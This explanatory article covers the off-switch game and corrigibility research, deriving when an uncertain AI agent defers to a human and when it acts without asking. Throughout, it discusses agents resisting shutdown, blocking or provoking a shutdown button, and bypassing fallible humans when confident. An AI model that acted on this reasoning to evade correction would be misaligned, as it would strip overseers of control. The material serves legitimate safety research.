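# Does uncertainty about objectives keep AI agents deferential when their models are wrong?

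## What is the off-switch game, and what does deference mean in it?

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of an AI agent that can act on its own judgement or let a human stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *The Off-Switch Game* to work out when such an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, an agent that is unsure what the human wants does best by waiting for the human's approval, so long as the human decides well. The result also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human are sound. The four researchers left for later work the question of whether the agent still waits when those beliefs are wrong.

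In this literature, an agent's "beliefs" are the probabilities it uses in its calculations. Its reward function is the rule it uses to score outcomes, and it "wants" the outcomes that score highly. A reward function is much the same as what economists call a utility function.

### Why an agent might resist shutdown

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value its own existence. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) illustrated this with a chess-playing robot. Once turned off, the robot plays no more chess, so its reward function gives a very low score to any action that ends in shutdown. If the robot can foresee shutdown and has some means of preventing it, preventing it will score higher, even though nobody programmed in a survival instinct. Russell (2019), one of the off-switch game's designers, summarized the argument in *Provably Beneficial AI* as "You can't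 fetch the coffee if you're dead". Other lecture slides by Russell conclude that the robot must disable its off switch, because it must fetch the coffee and can't do so if dead.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, mentions that the argument does not apply to some odd goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. Some people reject the argument outright and hold that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite that view, and they designed their game to replace informal arguments with a solvable decision problem.

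A year earlier, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had treated this worry as a design problem in *Corrigibility*. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' power to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. To make the problem concrete, they focused on a shutdown button. The shutdown problem is to find a reward function under which the agent shuts down when the programmers press the button, has no incentive to cause or prevent the press, makes any helper or successor it builds obey the button too, and otherwise does its ordinary job.

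The difficulty lies in choosing how much the agent should value shutting down. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent, that there is a 30% chance the programmers will press the button, and that shutting down on command is worth 2. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If blocking the button reduces the agent's payoff by 1, it gets 9 for certain by blocking, so it blocks. If shutting down on command is instead worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 13, but an agent that can provoke the programmers into pressing it gets 20. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general, and they warned that an agent of the second type might deliberately do harm so that its programmers would press the button. Setting the two values equal removes both incentives in this simple case, but the more general indifference method they examined failed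 some of their five conditions.

The formulation in *Corrigibility* has changed little in ten years. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls for an agent that shuts down safely on command, neither blocks nor forces the command, and otherwise works effectively. It treats this problem as a special case of an assistance game, the family that also includes the off-switch game.

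### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and an AI share the human's payoff, but only the human knows what that payoff is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined these games, and its title, shortened to CIRL, is their older name. The game begins with a random draw of a starting situation and a set of human preferences, written θ, from a probability distribution. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution, which serves as the AI's prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possibilities before it sees evidence. In each round, both players see the situation and act, then observe each other's action and receive the reward that θ assigns.

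In an assistance game, the robot shares the human's payoff but does not take on the human's tastes. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer that they want coffee, but designers don't want it to want coffee for itself. Its objective is always to bring about what the human values, and evidence changes only its estimate of what that is.

The robot learns the human's preferences from her actions, so she can do better by choosing them with the robot in mind. In an example from the same paper, a paperclip is worth θ dollars and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items of her choice, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. In Russell's slides, the robot takes this as a sign of a strong preference and makes 90 more staples, for a total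 of $46.92. If she instead makes one of each, her own turn yields only $1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

### The rules of the off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game reduced to one round. Its standard illustration comes from Russell, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells it. An AI assistant is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Let U be the value of the booking to Alice, with no booking counting as 0. Alice knows U, but the assistant has only a prior over it. In one version, the prior treats every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely, so there is a 60% probability that U is positive, meaning Alice would be glad of the booking.

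The assistant moves first. It can act at once and make the booking. It can switch itself off, and nothing happens. Or it can propose the booking and wait, in which case Alice either approves, and the assistant books, or rejects, which amounts to switching the assistant off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Assistant's choice | Alice would approve | Alice would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
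| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Alice's answer matters only in the middle row, because she never gets to give one in the other two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use acting at once to represent every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. They compare the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model of many messier situations, and they leave out details such as a penalty for disabling the switch, a second human, or a human who is unsure what the robot plans to do.

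Deference is the middle row, where the assistant proposes an action, waits for Alice's answer, and must follow it. Asking alone is not enough because, as Neth points out, an assistant that can still go ahead after hearing "no" has gained information without giving up the choice. Asking and deferring lead to the same result only if the assistant would always follow the answer anyway.

Two quantities summarize what a prior implies for this choice. The expected gain G is the probability-weighted value of the cases where the booking is good for Alice. The expected loss L is the probability-weighted harm in the cases where it is bad. Acting at once is worth G minus L, and switching off is worth 0. The value of waiting depends on how Alice decides.

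In this model, a rational human approves exactly when U is zero or more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisily rational human, who usually chooses the better option but errs more often when little is at stake. She approves with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures the noise. Her behaviour approaches the rational human's as β shrinks towards zero, and her probability of approving approaches 50% as β grows without limit. With β at 10, she would wrongly approve a hotel worth −5 to her about 38% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2% of the time.

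Neth uses a simpler measure, the error rate ε: the probability that the human approves an action she would dislike or rejects one she would like, whatever the stakes. Such errors can come from Alice's poor judgement, but also from a bad line that garbles her answer, or from her lying, deceiving herself, or answering strategically. The game requires her answer to depend on U at least to some extent. If she pressed the switch at random, the assistant would learn nothing about the hotel from her answer.

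### Uncertainty inside a model, and doubt about the model

The basic game makes the strong assumption that chance draws U from the same distribution the assistant uses as its prior. The assistant does not know what Alice thinks of the hotel, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of U are correct.

This is uncertainty inside a model. Alice may value the booking at 45 or at −15, and the assistant's model includes both possibilities with suitable probabilities. When she answers, the assistant can give more weight to the possibilities under which she would have given that answer.

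A model is misspecified if it leaves out the truth or assigns the wrong probabilities to the possibilities it includes. Suppose the assistant's model includes only Alices who weigh comfort against price, with values for the booking between −40 and 60. The real Alice is suing the hotel's owner, so the booking is worth −500 to her. The assistant can still calculate as before, but no evidence can correct the omission, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and hers starts at zero. In a milder case, the model includes the real Alice, but the prior gives a 1% chance that she would dislike the hotel when her past trips would justify 40%. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) uses the term about as broadly, both for a model of the data that differs from the true process and for a prior that fails to capture the decision maker's beliefs.

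Misspecification concern is an agent's allowance for the possibility that every model it uses is wrong. The assistant keeps using its list because it has no better one, but its decision rule allows for an Alice who is not on it. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) develops a formal theory of such choices for a decision maker who has several models and allows that each may be misspecified. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes this concern from ordinary uncertainty over models, which economists call ambiguity. Under ambiguity, the decision maker does not know which model in her set is correct but assumes that one of them is. Under misspecification concern, she uses the set without that assumption and allows that no feasible amount of further information would make her beliefs settle on any model in it.

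Economists often call this "misspecification", which confuses whether a model is wrong with whether the agent worries that it is. The assistant that doesn't know about the lawsuit may have no misspecification concern. Another assistant may hedge against versions of Alice that aren't on its list, even though the list is good.

This difference already underlies an objection that Soares and colleagues raised to relying on uncertainty about the reward function. They imagined designers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction but leave it unsure what produces satisfaction, believing they can always correct it by expressing displeasure. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist attempts to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about questions within a model that the designers got wrong. Soares and colleagues wrote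 that a system should ideally somehow understand that it may be flawed, but in 2015 they knew of no way to formalise this. Misspecification concern looks like a candidate, though it comes from a theory of economic decision makers, and its definition doesn't settle whether it makes an agent more or less deferential. An assistant that doubts its list of possible Alices has a reason to ask the real one, but it may also doubt its model of how reliably she answers.

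## Why does uncertainty about human preferences make an agent wait for approval?

In the off-switch game, a rational human allows good outcomes and stops bad ones. If Alice is rational, an assistant that waits for her answer therefore gets max(U, 0), which is U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative.

The assistant doesn't know U, so it has to average over its prior. The average of max(U, 0) counts each good case at its full value and each bad case as zero, which makes it equal to the expected gain G. Without Alice's answer, the assistant can only act at once, for G − L, or switch itself off, for 0, so its best option is worth max(G − L, 0). The advantage of waiting over that option is

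G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

G is the value of the bookings Alice would approve, and L is the harm from those she would reject. If G is larger than L, the assistant would make the booking if it couldn't wait, so waiting avoids L. If L is larger, it would switch itself off if it couldn't wait, so waiting gains G.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this advantage Δ and treat it as the agent's incentive to let a human switch it off. They proved in Theorem 1 that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. They also proved that Δ is positive if the agent gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero. In that case neither G nor L is zero, so the smaller of the two isn't zero either.

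### The hotel in numbers

The prior spreads U evenly from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice would approve the booking, and the bookings she would approve are worth 30 on average. The difference of 8 is L, the 40% chance of a bad booking times its average harm of 20.

Neth also works through a more confident assistant, whose range runs from −10 to 90. It is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the assistant still does better by asking, though only by half a point. The same arithmetic covers an assistant that is 99% sure, and one that expects Alice to dislike the hotel:

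| Range of U in the prior | Chance that Alice dislikes the hotel | Act at once | Switch off | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 0 | 49.005 | 0.005 |
| −60 to 40 | 60% | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The advantage falls faster than the doubt. Between the top two rows, the chance of a bad booking drops from 40% to 10%, and the average harm of a bad booking drops from 20 to 5. Each falls to a quarter of what it was, so their product, L, falls to a sixteenth, from 8 to 0.5.

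The bottom row mirrors the top one. This assistant would switch itself off if it had to decide alone, since booking is worth −10 on average. It asks anyway, because there is a 40% chance that Alice would like the hotel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same symmetry when they replaced the uniform range with a normal distribution (a bell curve). The advantage of waiting is largest when the average of U is near zero and shrinks as the average moves away in either direction.

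The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the bell curve narrows. If the average is fixed at 10, the advantage is about 4.0 with a standard deviation of 20, about 0.8 with a standard deviation of 10, and about 0.04 with a standard deviation of 5. It never reaches zero while any spread remains, so the theorem holds even for an agent that is almost sure it is right, though its reason to wait may be tiny.

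### Why uncertainty alone is not enough

Uncertainty about its objective changes an agent's behavior only if the agent can learn more about that objective. If the assistant can't learn more about Alice's preferences, it can replace its whole range from −40 to 60 with the average, 10, and make the same choice. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, points out that this shortcut fails once the agent can acquire more evidence about the true objective. He considers this flow of preference information from humans to machines, while the machine is running, the main difference between his proposed kind of AI and the usual kind that pursues a fixed objective.

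A switch pressed at random provides no such evidence. If a coin flip decided whether the assistant went ahead, waiting would be worth half of 10, or 5, so the assistant would do better to book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to lightning striking the robot.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hadfield-Menell said the incentive to wait depends on two conditions. The agent must be uncertain how to evaluate its own action, and it must know that the person's behaviour reveals something about that evaluation. The incentive arises, in his account, because the person pressing the off switch is correlated with the action being bad, or at least worse than shutting down.

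### Free information never hurts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older result about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of that result in 1967. Torsell (2024) traces the puzzle that prompted the proof to the philosopher A. J. Ayer in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer imagined a bet on a horse named Eclipse. One estimate of its chances uses only the fact that the champion jockey will ride, while another uses that fact and many others. The puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the estimate based on more evidence when each may be correct relative to its evidence.

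Good's answer was that an agent which maximises expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it decides. The hotel shows why. The table splits the value of each option according to Alice's answer, with each entry already multiplied by the probability of that answer:

| | Alice says yes | Alice says no | Total |
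|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 18 | −8 | 10 |
| Don't book | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better option for each answer | 18 | 0 | 18 |

An assistant that decides before hearing Alice has to pick one row for both columns, so it can get at most 10. If it waits, it can pick the better entry in each column, for a total of 18. Picking column by column can never be worse, since the assistant can still pick the same row in both. Good's proof generalises this to any number of options and possible observations. Learning makes no difference only if the same option is best whatever the agent observes, which corresponds to a prior that leaves no doubt about the sign of U.

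The idea is older than Good's note. Torsell finds the same strategy in an unpublished manuscript by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and closely related arguments in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. L. J. Savage, whose theory of rational choice Good used, proved a version in 1954.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spelled out the proof's assumptions. The agent must be sure that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best option; some agents that don't meet these conditions can rationally refuse free information. The observation must also leave the options and the state of the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Neth raises a similar possibility for the hotel: the assistant's proposal might itself change what Alice wants.

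Good's setting also differs from the off-switch game. Good's agent keeps all its options after it learns something, while an assistant that defers can't book after a "no". If Alice is rational, the assistant loses nothing by this, because a booking that she rejects is worth −20 on average and the assistant wouldn't want to make it. Obeying her can lead to a worse result only if her answers can be mistaken.

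### A wrong prior does no harm by itself

The derivation so far has used the assistant's prior to calculate G and L, but the main conclusion holds even if the prior is wrong. For each possible value of U, waiting yields max(U, 0), while acting yields U and switching off yields 0. If the hotel is worth 45 to Alice, waiting and acting both yield 45. If it is worth −15, waiting yields 0 and acting yields −15. Waiting does no worse than acting or switching off for any value of U, so it can't do worse on average, whatever probabilities the assistant assigns to those values. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports that the result holds whatever the robot's belief state is.

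Suppose the assistant's prior runs from −10 to 90, but hotels like this one are actually worth between −40 and 60 to people like Alice. The assistant believes that asking is worth only half a point more than booking, which is enough for it to ask. Alice's average outcome is 18, compared with 10 if it had booked immediately. She does as well as she would have if its prior had been correct.

In a more dramatic case, the assistant's model leaves out the lawsuit that makes the booking worth −500 to Alice. The model still includes some milder reasons for disliking the hotel, so the assistant waits, and Alice says no. Her answer prevents a harm the assistant could not have foreseen. The assistant doesn't need to know why she might refuse, as long as it gives some probability to her having a good reason.

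This protection can fail if the assistant has ruled out every case in which Alice would dislike the hotel. Suppose its prior runs from 10 to 90. Acting at once and waiting are then both worth 50. Theorem 1, which Russell states as a "nonnegative incentive", still holds because the advantage of waiting is zero rather than negative. The Alice with the lawsuit will still stop an assistant that breaks ties in favour of asking, but one that breaks them in favour of acting will leave her 500 worse off.

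The argument also depends on the assistant being sure that Alice will answer correctly, which is separate from its beliefs about the hotel. Without that certainty, waiting is no longer dominant. If Alice might reject a hotel worth 45 to her, waiting can do worse than acting when U is 45, and the choice between them starts to depend on the probabilities in the prior.

### What happens when the agent is certain

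Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Corollary 1 covers the extreme case in which the agent is certain of U. Waiting is then an optimal choice only if the human is rational. Suppose the assistant is certain that the hotel is worth 45 to Alice. If she is sure to approve it, waiting is worth 45, the same as booking at once. If there is a 1% chance that she will reject it, waiting is worth 0.99 × 45 = 44.55, so the assistant books without asking. If the assistant is instead certain that she would dislike the hotel, any chance that she would approve it by mistake makes waiting worse than switching off.

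An agent that is uncertain about Alice's preferences can benefit from her answer, and this benefit can outweigh some risk that she answers badly. Without that uncertainty, the agent has nothing to gain from asking, so even the smallest risk of a bad answer is enough reason not to wait for her. A conventional agent treats its reward function as settled, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch unless it believes that the human never errs.

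An agent can be certain about Alice's tastes and still be uncertain about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent could know a human's utility function exactly but not know an important fact that she knows. For example, an assistant that knows precisely how much Alice values quiet may not know that builders are working next door to the hotel. It would still have a reason to ask her, because it would be unsure what this booking is worth.

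In the basic game, the agent's beliefs about U are given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a version in which the agent learns them. Before the agent decides anything, the human sends it a message with some of her past choices. In the paper's running example, she compares risottos that differ only in butter content, measured on a scale from 1 to 9. She prefers 6.5 to 3.5, for instance, and 7 to 5. From eight such comparisons, a machine-learning method called a Gaussian process infers a range of possible curves relating butter to taste. The agent can then make a new recipe at once, stick with the existing one, or let the human decide between them.

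They reproduced the earlier results in this setting, where the human can make mistakes because she struggles to tell similar options apart. They found that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. They also showed that the human has no incentive to lie in her message.

In their example, error-free comparisons show the order of Alice's preferences but not their strength, so any number of differently shaped curves would fit the same answers. The robot must rely on its prior to judge whether she prefers one risotto slightly or greatly. With a rational human, the robot still defers, because waiting is best whatever the sizes of the gains and losses. But Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the distribution from which nature draws the human's tastes and the amount of noise in her choices. The robot therefore starts with a correct prior,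 and the model can't show what happens under a bad one.

### The trade-off for designers

If uncertainty makes an agent more willing to accept correction, a designer might want to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer building a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how the value of an action is distributed across customers, and the robot will receive a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by having it treat this signal as less reliable than it is.

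In plots for normally distributed values and noise, the robot's incentive to wait increases with its uncertainty, but the value it produces for the customer rises and then falls. That value peaks when the robot's uncertainty equals that of the correct Bayesian posterior, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot weighed the evidence correctly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* describes this as a fine balance. A robot that is too certain may resist correction by a human it considers irrational, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is of little use.

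If the robot had only one possible action and the human never made mistakes, extra uncertainty would do no harm, because the human would still make the right decision. It does harm partly because the robot has to decide what to propose. Suppose the assistant can choose between two hotels, one worth 50 to Alice and the other worth 5. Based on her past remarks, there is a 90% chance that the better one is the hotel by the sea. An assistant that trusts these remarks proposes that hotel, for an expected value of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 5 = 45.5. One that dismisses them as noise has to guess, for an expected value of 27.5. Alice would approve either hotel, since both are better than none, so her veto doesn't prevent this loss.

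If there are ten hotels, nine of them worth 5, and the remarks still identify the best one with 90% probability, trusting the remarks is still worth 45.5, but guessing is now worth only 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found in simulations that the more actions the robot could choose from, the more value the designer had to sacrifice to give it the same incentive to wait. They concluded that incentives for oversight are probably harder to create when an AI's decisions are more complex.

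These are numerical results for one family of distributions, so they don't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere, but they reveal a problem that Theorem 1 doesn't show. When the human is rational, the agent doesn't need an accurate prior to wait, but it does need accurate beliefs about which proposals are promising to be useful. The designer can locate the peak only if her market research is right and she knows how noisy the customer's signals are. If she makes the agent too confident, it will be harder to correct, and if she makes it too uncertain, it will waste its customers' time. She will be tempted to err towards confidence, because customers will notice the wasted time every day.

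### Other ways of learning what the human wants

In the basic game, the assistant can get evidence about U only from Alice's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that this is an important limitation, because an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Suppose the assistant can read Alice's private messages and work out exactly what the hotel is worth to her. It can then book whenever U is positive and do nothing otherwise. This is worth 18 under the original prior, the same as waiting for her approval, so asking her no longer has an advantage. With a single hotel and a rational Alice, no source of information can do better, because her answer already secures max(U, 0). If she sometimes makes mistakes, or if her messages also reveal which of ten hotels she would like best, reading them is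 worth more than asking.

Good's theorem gives the agent a reason to want information, whether or not it comes from a human who can switch the agent off. The case for deference therefore depends on the human knowing something that the agent can't learn as well in another way, and on the agent's model of how the human makes decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested looking for agents whose behaviour is robust across a class of human decision rules, not just a single assumed one.

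## How much human error does it take to end the agent's deference?

Suppose that Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, and that the assistant knows how often. With probability ε she rejects a hotel she would like, and with the same probability she approves one she would dislike. If the hotel is good, waiting now secures the gain only with probability 1 − ε. If it is bad, the harm gets past her with probability ε. Waiting is therefore worth

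G(1 − ε) − Lε.

Booking at once is still worth G − L, so waiting beats it by L − ε(G + L), which is positive only if ε is below L/(G + L). Waiting beats switching off, which is worth 0, only if ε is below G/(G + L). The assistant waits if both conditions hold, which means

ε < min(G, L) / (G + L).

### The threshold for the hotel

For the range from −40 to 60, G is 18 and L is 8, so the threshold is 8/26, or about 30.8%. The assistant will still ask Alice if she gets 30% of her answers wrong. For the range from −10 to 90, the threshold is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, the figure Neth reports for this case.

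| Range of U in the prior | G | L | Error rate that ends waiting | What the assistant does above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 30.8% | Books at once |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | Books at once |
| −1 to 99 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% | Books at once |
| −60 to 40 | 8 | 18 | 30.8% | Switches itself off |

An assistant that is 99% sure Alice will like the hotel stops asking if she errs more than about once in 9,800 answers. For evenly spread ranges like these, the error rate a confident assistant tolerates is roughly the square of its doubt, so a tenfold drop in doubt cuts the tolerance about a hundredfold. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, one can describe an agent confident enough to go ahead without asking, so no human is reliable enough to rule the problem out.

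Confidence matters here because it usually makes L small, but L also depends on how bad the bad cases are. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 99% chance that the hotel is worth 45 and a 1% chance that it is worth −500. It is as confident as the assistant in the third row, but L is now 5 and the threshold is about 10%, roughly a thousand times higher. An agent that expects to be right will still defer to a fallible human if it gives a small probability to a large enough loss.

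The threshold is highest when G equals L, where it is 50%, the error rate of someone deciding by coin flip.

### A noisily rational human

A constant error rate is crude, because people rarely reject something they would love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked instead with the noisily rational human, whose errors cluster where little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Writing π(U) for the probability that the human approves an action worth U, their Theorem 2 gives the advantage of waiting as

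Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

The variance σ² measures how uncertain the robot is about U. E[π′] is the slope of the human's approval curve, averaged over the robot's beliefs about U, so it measures how much more likely she is to approve a slightly better action. The curve is steepest around U = 0, where each extra point of value raises the probability of approval by about 2.5 percentage points when β is 10, and it is almost flat for very good and very bad actions. The product σ²E[π′] is the benefit of asking someone who is more likely to approve better actions.

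C is a correction, where the human overrides what the robot would have done deciding alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so the human corrects it by pressing the off switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the human corrects it by letting it go ahead. The term |μ|Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were independent of U, as when lightning trips the switch.

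The formula follows from Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution. The lemma implies that the value of waiting, E[U·π(U)], equals μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. When μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of waiting leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the human presses the switch.

The table below works this out for a mean of 10 and a noise level β of 10:

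| Standard deviation σ | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Advantage of waiting, noisy human | Advantage of waiting, rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.0 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | −2.3 | 0.04 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0 |

As σ goes to 0, the benefit of asking vanishes but the loss from mistaken corrections remains, so Δ approaches −|μ|Pr(C). This limit is zero if the human is rational, but it is negative if the human is noisy, and the robot then has a substantial reason to act without asking. The limit agrees with Corollary 1.

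Under Theorem 2, if μ is zero, the robot waits however noisy the human is, provided her answers track U at all, because it has no best guess for her to override. If the average slope is negative, meaning she tends to approve worse actions more readily, the robot never waits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the combination of low σ and high β with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely, and the toddler could hardly understand a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly. The researchers conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler "a big red off switch". They add that the argument depends on the passenger's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) write that a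 car should yield when its owner takes the wheel because it is going too fast in snow, but that it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

Most people will agree with the car about the toddler because they share its confidence that it is driving well. But the inequality would give the same result if a faulty sensor had made the car equally confident.

### Which errors drive the agent away

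Theorem 2 holds for any smooth approval curve, but it requires the robot's belief to be bell-shaped, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply it only to the noisily rational human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* considers both the bell-shaped belief and the noisily rational human unnatural in many cases. It allows the robot any belief and models the human as "p-rational", meaning that she picks the better option with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Since she has only two options, any kind of irrationality amounts to some probability of picking the worse one. The paper treats her as a rational player whose utility function is sometimes randomly reversed, so ordinary game theory applies.

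The assistant's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and Alice's probability of choosing correctly in each case. The first three determine G and L. The last two allow different error rates for good and bad actions. If Alice rejects a good action with probability r and approves a bad one with probability a, waiting is worth G(1 − r) − La, and the assistant prefers to book at once when Gr is greater than L(1 − a).

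Wrong approvals and wrong rejections affect deference differently. Suppose Alice never rejects a hotel she would like but approves half of the ones she would dislike. For the confident assistant with the range from −10 to 90, waiting is then worth 40.25 and booking 40, so it asks. If she instead catches every bad hotel but turns down one good hotel in fifty, waiting is worth 39.69, so the assistant books without asking. A human who approves too readily never gives a confident agent a reason to act without asking, since the worst she can do is let it carry out what it would have done anyway. A slightly overcautious human does give it a reason, even though she is the better safeguard against a bad booking. For an agent that would otherwise switch itself off, wrong approvals rather than wrong rejections make it stop asking.

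The five numbers in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* are enough only if the human's chance of erring doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is, although the paper claims they cover arbitrary irrationality. For a noisily rational human, that chance does depend on the action's value, and the difference is large. With the same range from −10 to 90, Alice can answer wrongly about 8% of the time before the assistant stops waiting, compared with 1.2% if she is equally likely to err on every hotel. At that point she wrongly rejects about a third of the hotels worth 5 to her but only about one in twenty of those worth 20. A human's error rate is therefore of little use in judging whether an agent should defer to her unless one also knows how much she loses through her errors.

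### Listening without obeying

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* starts from the fact that an agent can't be sure it has learned what the human really prefers. A faulty communication channel can be repaired, but lying and self-deception are harder to rule out. An agent that allows for them will set ε above zero, and even a small ε is enough to end a confident agent's deference.

The result doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free information never hurts, because Good's agent can still book after hearing "no", while an assistant that defers can't. When Neth sets ε at 2% for the range from −10 to 90, waiting is worth 39.68, less than the 40 from booking at once, even though the assistant meets all of Good's conditions.

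Before Alice answers, the assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel. After a "no", this falls to about 16%. But a good hotel is worth 45 on average and a bad one −5, so booking is still worth about 2.8 and the assistant would go ahead. Since it would book whatever she said, hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, the same as booking without her answer. Deferring is worth less because the assistant would have to obey a "no" even though it expects booking to be better.

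Below the error threshold, therefore, an agent free to ignore Alice's "no" would still follow it. Above the threshold, only a binding commitment would make the agent stop, and the agent has no reason to make one. Neth also describes agents that would rationally decline to listen in the first place, but the failure to stop doesn't depend on them.

### Is such an agent right not to defer?

An obvious objection is that the assistant is behaving well, since a good assistant should book the hotel if Alice's answers are unreliable and the evidence for the hotel is strong. Neth grants that the assistant is rational by its own standards, and that its reasoning also looks acceptable from outside if its prior is reasonable, though the same reasoning can look terrible if the prior is strange.

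The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to free designers from specifying a correct reward function. They could leave the agent uncertain and rely on it to wait for correction. Once humans can err, whether the agent waits depends on its prior, and Neth presumes that a correct prior over human preferences is as hard to specify as a correct reward function. The agent would still have an incentive to listen, but Neth calls this "cold comfort" because it might ignore what it heard. More generally, *The Veto Variable* (2026) states that deference depends on the agent's uncertainty being calibrated and the human being sufficiently rational, and that it degrades if either condition weakens.

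Neth's high-stakes example, adapted from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The agent is confident that people would accept this and goes ahead without asking. Suppose it puts a 99% chance on the plan being worth 50 and a 1% chance on its being worth −50. It will then defer only to someone whose error rate is below 1%. If the bad case is worth −5,000, that threshold rises to nearly 50%, and the agent will ask almost anyone. The decision depends on how much harm the agent thinks an unwanted orange sky would do, which its designers might get wrong.

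The burden is still somewhat lighter than Neth's comparison suggests, because a reward function has to rank outcomes correctly for the agent to behave well, while a prior only has to give enough weight to bad outcomes for the agent to wait. A designer can err on the side of too much weight. An agent whose L far exceeds its G will switch itself off when a fallible human could have approved something useful, but that failure is much less dangerous than acting unasked.

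Another reply to Neth is that such cases will be rare. He answers that even one could be catastrophic if it can't be undone, and that misleading signals about preferences are common enough that nobody should assume the cases are rare without an argument.

### When the human can't tell the options apart

Benavoli and colleagues replace the reversed utility function with a human who reasons within limits and struggles to tell similar options apart. They consider it unrealistic to model an irrational human as someone who picks what she likes least, and they object that the robot in that model never learns her preferences. Their main proposition has four cases:

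| | Robot has no uncertainty about her preferences | Robot is uncertain about them |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational human | Waiting is at least as good as any alternative | Waiting is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational human | Waiting is never optimal | Waiting may or may not be optimal |

The bottom right cell is the one that matters in practice, and there uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. As with the error threshold, the robot has to compare the expected values. The paper's general formula depends on the averages and spread of the robot's learned belief and on how noisy the human's choices are.

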